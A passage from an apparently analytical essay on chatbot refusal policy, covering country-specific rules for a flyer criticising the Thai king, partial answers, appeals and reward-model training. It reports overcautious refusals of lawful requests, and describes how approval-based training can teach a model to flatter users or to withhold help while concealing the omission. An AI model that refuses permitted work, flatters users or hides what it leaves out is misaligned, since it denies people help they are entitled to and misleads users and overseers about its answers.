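| Refuse only in Thailand | Flyer | Refusal that cites the law | Helps to enforce an unjust law |
| Warn in Thailand, then write it | Flyer | Warning, then the flyer if the user still wants it | The company may still be breaking the law |

Refusing this flyer in every country is the hardest policy to defend, because the Australian loses lawful speech and the company gains little legal protection. Yet in the Board's tests from Australia, some models already refused it.

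Writing the flyer for users in every country fits the Board's view that laws against criticising a government violate freedom of expression. But the user in Bangkok would bear much of the risk and may not realise how serious it is. Thailand could also block the service, and then Thai users would lose its help with everything else.

Refusing only in Thailand resembles geo-blocking, in which a platform hides a post in one country but leaves it up elsewhere. The Board regards this as a less restrictive way to comply with a bad law. Under the United Nations' guiding principles for business, companies should look for such ways to honour human rights when national law conflicts with them. The method works less well for a chatbot, because someone in Brisbane can email the flyer to Bangkok. But a company can reasonably claim that it complied with Thai law even if it doesn't police what Australians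 send to their friends.

A user's location is also a poor guide to their risk. A tourist in Bangkok may be planning a protest back home, while a Thai student in Brisbane may have to return to Thailand next year. A warning suits both better than a refusal because they know details of their own situation that aren't available to the model. But a warning won't protect the developer if Thai law forbids it to write a protest flyer.

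A country-specific rule should be separate from the model's training, or it will apply in every product built on the model. OpenAI could make such a rule a "system" rule. Its "root" rules apply everywhere and nobody can override them, but it can vary system rules by product or by user characteristics such as age. Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 version puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" as a purpose of root rules. The effect on the student in Brisbane depends largely on whose laws count as applicable.

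No experiment has compared how people in the two countries judge these four policies. Australians would presumably object most to the first. Thai opinion is harder to predict. It is also harder to measure, because a respondent who defended the flyer might be taking a legal risk. Even if Thais overwhelmingly supported a refusal, that would be a weak argument for refusing the minority who want to criticise their king.

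One global standard is easier to justify when the harm is the same everywhere, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. A rule that varied by country would only encourage people to disguise their location.

### Narrower restrictions

A company can avoid many unwelcome refusals by restricting its models less. OpenAI has promised since February 2025 to let people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". According to Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, The Future of Free Speech's first review of chatbots, in 2024, found that broad and vague usage policies often led to undue restrictions.

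One way to narrow a restriction, shown in examples from the 2025 Model Spec, is to withhold only the objectionable part and tell the user it has been withheld. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write it without the exclusion and explain why. If a user asks for an explicit sex scene, the model should offer a version that isn't graphic and acknowledge the difference.

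The experiments on refusals didn't test these candid partial answers. OpenAI could easily do so by comparing how often users abandon the conversation after a candid partial answer and after a complete refusal.

Developers can also exempt text that users supply. Under the 2025 Spec, a model may translate, summarise or correct most sensitive material from a user, as long as it adds nothing forbidden. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the material. Similarly, a company that felt it had to refuse to write flyers about the Thai king could still correct the spelling in a protester's own draft. This would help the protester more than a refusal would, though a Thai court might not accept the distinction.

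A third method is to respond to the purpose a user states. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. If they say they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy, it should refuse. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime. The refusal would do little to prevent a bombing, since the formula is in school textbooks.

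This rule is easy to evade because a bomber can ask again without stating the purpose. But it doesn't block the many people who have a harmless reason to ask, and few users would object to refusing someone who has admitted a harmful purpose.

### Appeals and corrections

Even a narrow rule will sometimes stop a harmless request. On social media, users can appeal and the platform can restore their posts. With a chatbot, the closest equivalent is to add context and ask again, which is fast and private but doesn't clearly show the company that it made a mistake. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so users have to think of adding context themselves.

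A formal appeal would let a person or a stronger model review the refusal. Tyler's work on procedural justice gives some reason to expect this to help users accept refusals, although much more is at stake in a court case than in most chats. Appeals may also take too long. A novelist who asks a chatbot for a violent scene wants it now, and a successful appeal days later may be of very little use.

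Appeals may do more for later users than for the person who appeals. If a hundred nurses challenge refusals about drug doses, the company can find the pattern and retrain the model. OpenAI lists public feedback among the main reasons it changes its Model Spec, so it already has part of this process. Telling the nurses what changed would take little effort and might show them that their complaints mattered, though nobody has measured whether it would.

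The users with the strongest grounds for appealing a refusal may be the least able to do so, because a reviewer has to read the conversation. It would be risky for someone in Bangkok to submit a chat in which they asked the model to criticise the king. Women in American states that ban abortion may be just as reluctant to submit their questions about abortion pills. Companies can find over-refusals on such subjects by testing their models regularly, which doesn't require users to identify themselves.

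### Why user approval is a poor training signal

If companies base their reward models on users' preferences to avoid the problem, chatbots learn to give the answers people like best. This works for tone and clarity, but it rewards the wrong behaviour for restrictions.

In Zheng and colleagues' ratings of ethical appropriateness, when the motive was malicious, full compliance scored 0.31 points below the best possible case, partial compliance 0.87 below and an explained refusal 1.28 below. A model trained only on these scores would comply in full. If its developer subtracted 2 points from any answer that helps with a malicious request, full compliance would fall to −2.31 and partial compliance would become the best remaining answer. The model would then learn to leave out the harmful help and conceal what it withholds.

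For an open refusal to score highest, the company also has to penalise concealment. In this example, the penalty must exceed 0.41 points, the gap between partial compliance and an explained refusal. The real figure would differ, because these scores are averages from role-play and a reward model uses its own scale. Several existing reward models already rank partial compliance last, so they don't simply reproduce users' preferences. But the example shows that a rule against harmful content needs a separate rule about honesty.

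OpenAI has already had trouble using users' approval as a training signal. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. According to *SpecEval*, the incident led the company to disclose more about how it tests its models' behaviour. OpenAI was still reducing "overly flattering language" in a version of GPT-6 in October 2026, according to Releasebot.

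The current Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". It also warns against the opposite error of privately deciding what someone really wants, because this risks paternalism. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to relevant information but leave the decision to them.

The same idea could improve the training signal. If a company told raters what an answer left out before they scored it, partial compliance should lose some of its advantage. Raters would need only a general description, such as "this answer omits the quantities", so the company wouldn't have to show them anything dangerous. This would correct for concealment, but not for raters who still prefer the harmful answer when fully informed.

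### Which unpopular restrictions are worth keeping?

The main reason to keep a restriction that users dislike is that it protects people who aren't using the chatbot. In another example from the 2025 Spec, a pupil asks for new taunts to use on a gay schoolmate. The pupil would probably rate the taunts highly, but the schoolmate doesn't get to rate them. A ban on nerve agent recipes protects nearly everyone in the same way, and the dissatisfaction of people who asked for a recipe is no reason to drop it.

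Critics can argue that companies lose users' trust when they don't explain restrictions. A user who meets several pointless refusals may assume that the next one is pointless too, even if it concerns something dangerous. This is plausible, but nobody has followed users long enough to see whether their trust declines.

The reply also supports explaining restrictions rather than abandoning them. An explanation is risky when it tells an attacker which detail triggered the refusal, but a company can usually name the general danger without revealing that detail. For example, it can tell the pupil that the chatbot won't write insults about someone's sexuality, or tell a chemist that it won't help make chemical weapons.

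A company should probably drop a restriction if it would be embarrassed to give the real reason for it. For example, few companies would want to tell a user in Brisbane that they can't have a flyer because it would be illegal in Thailand.
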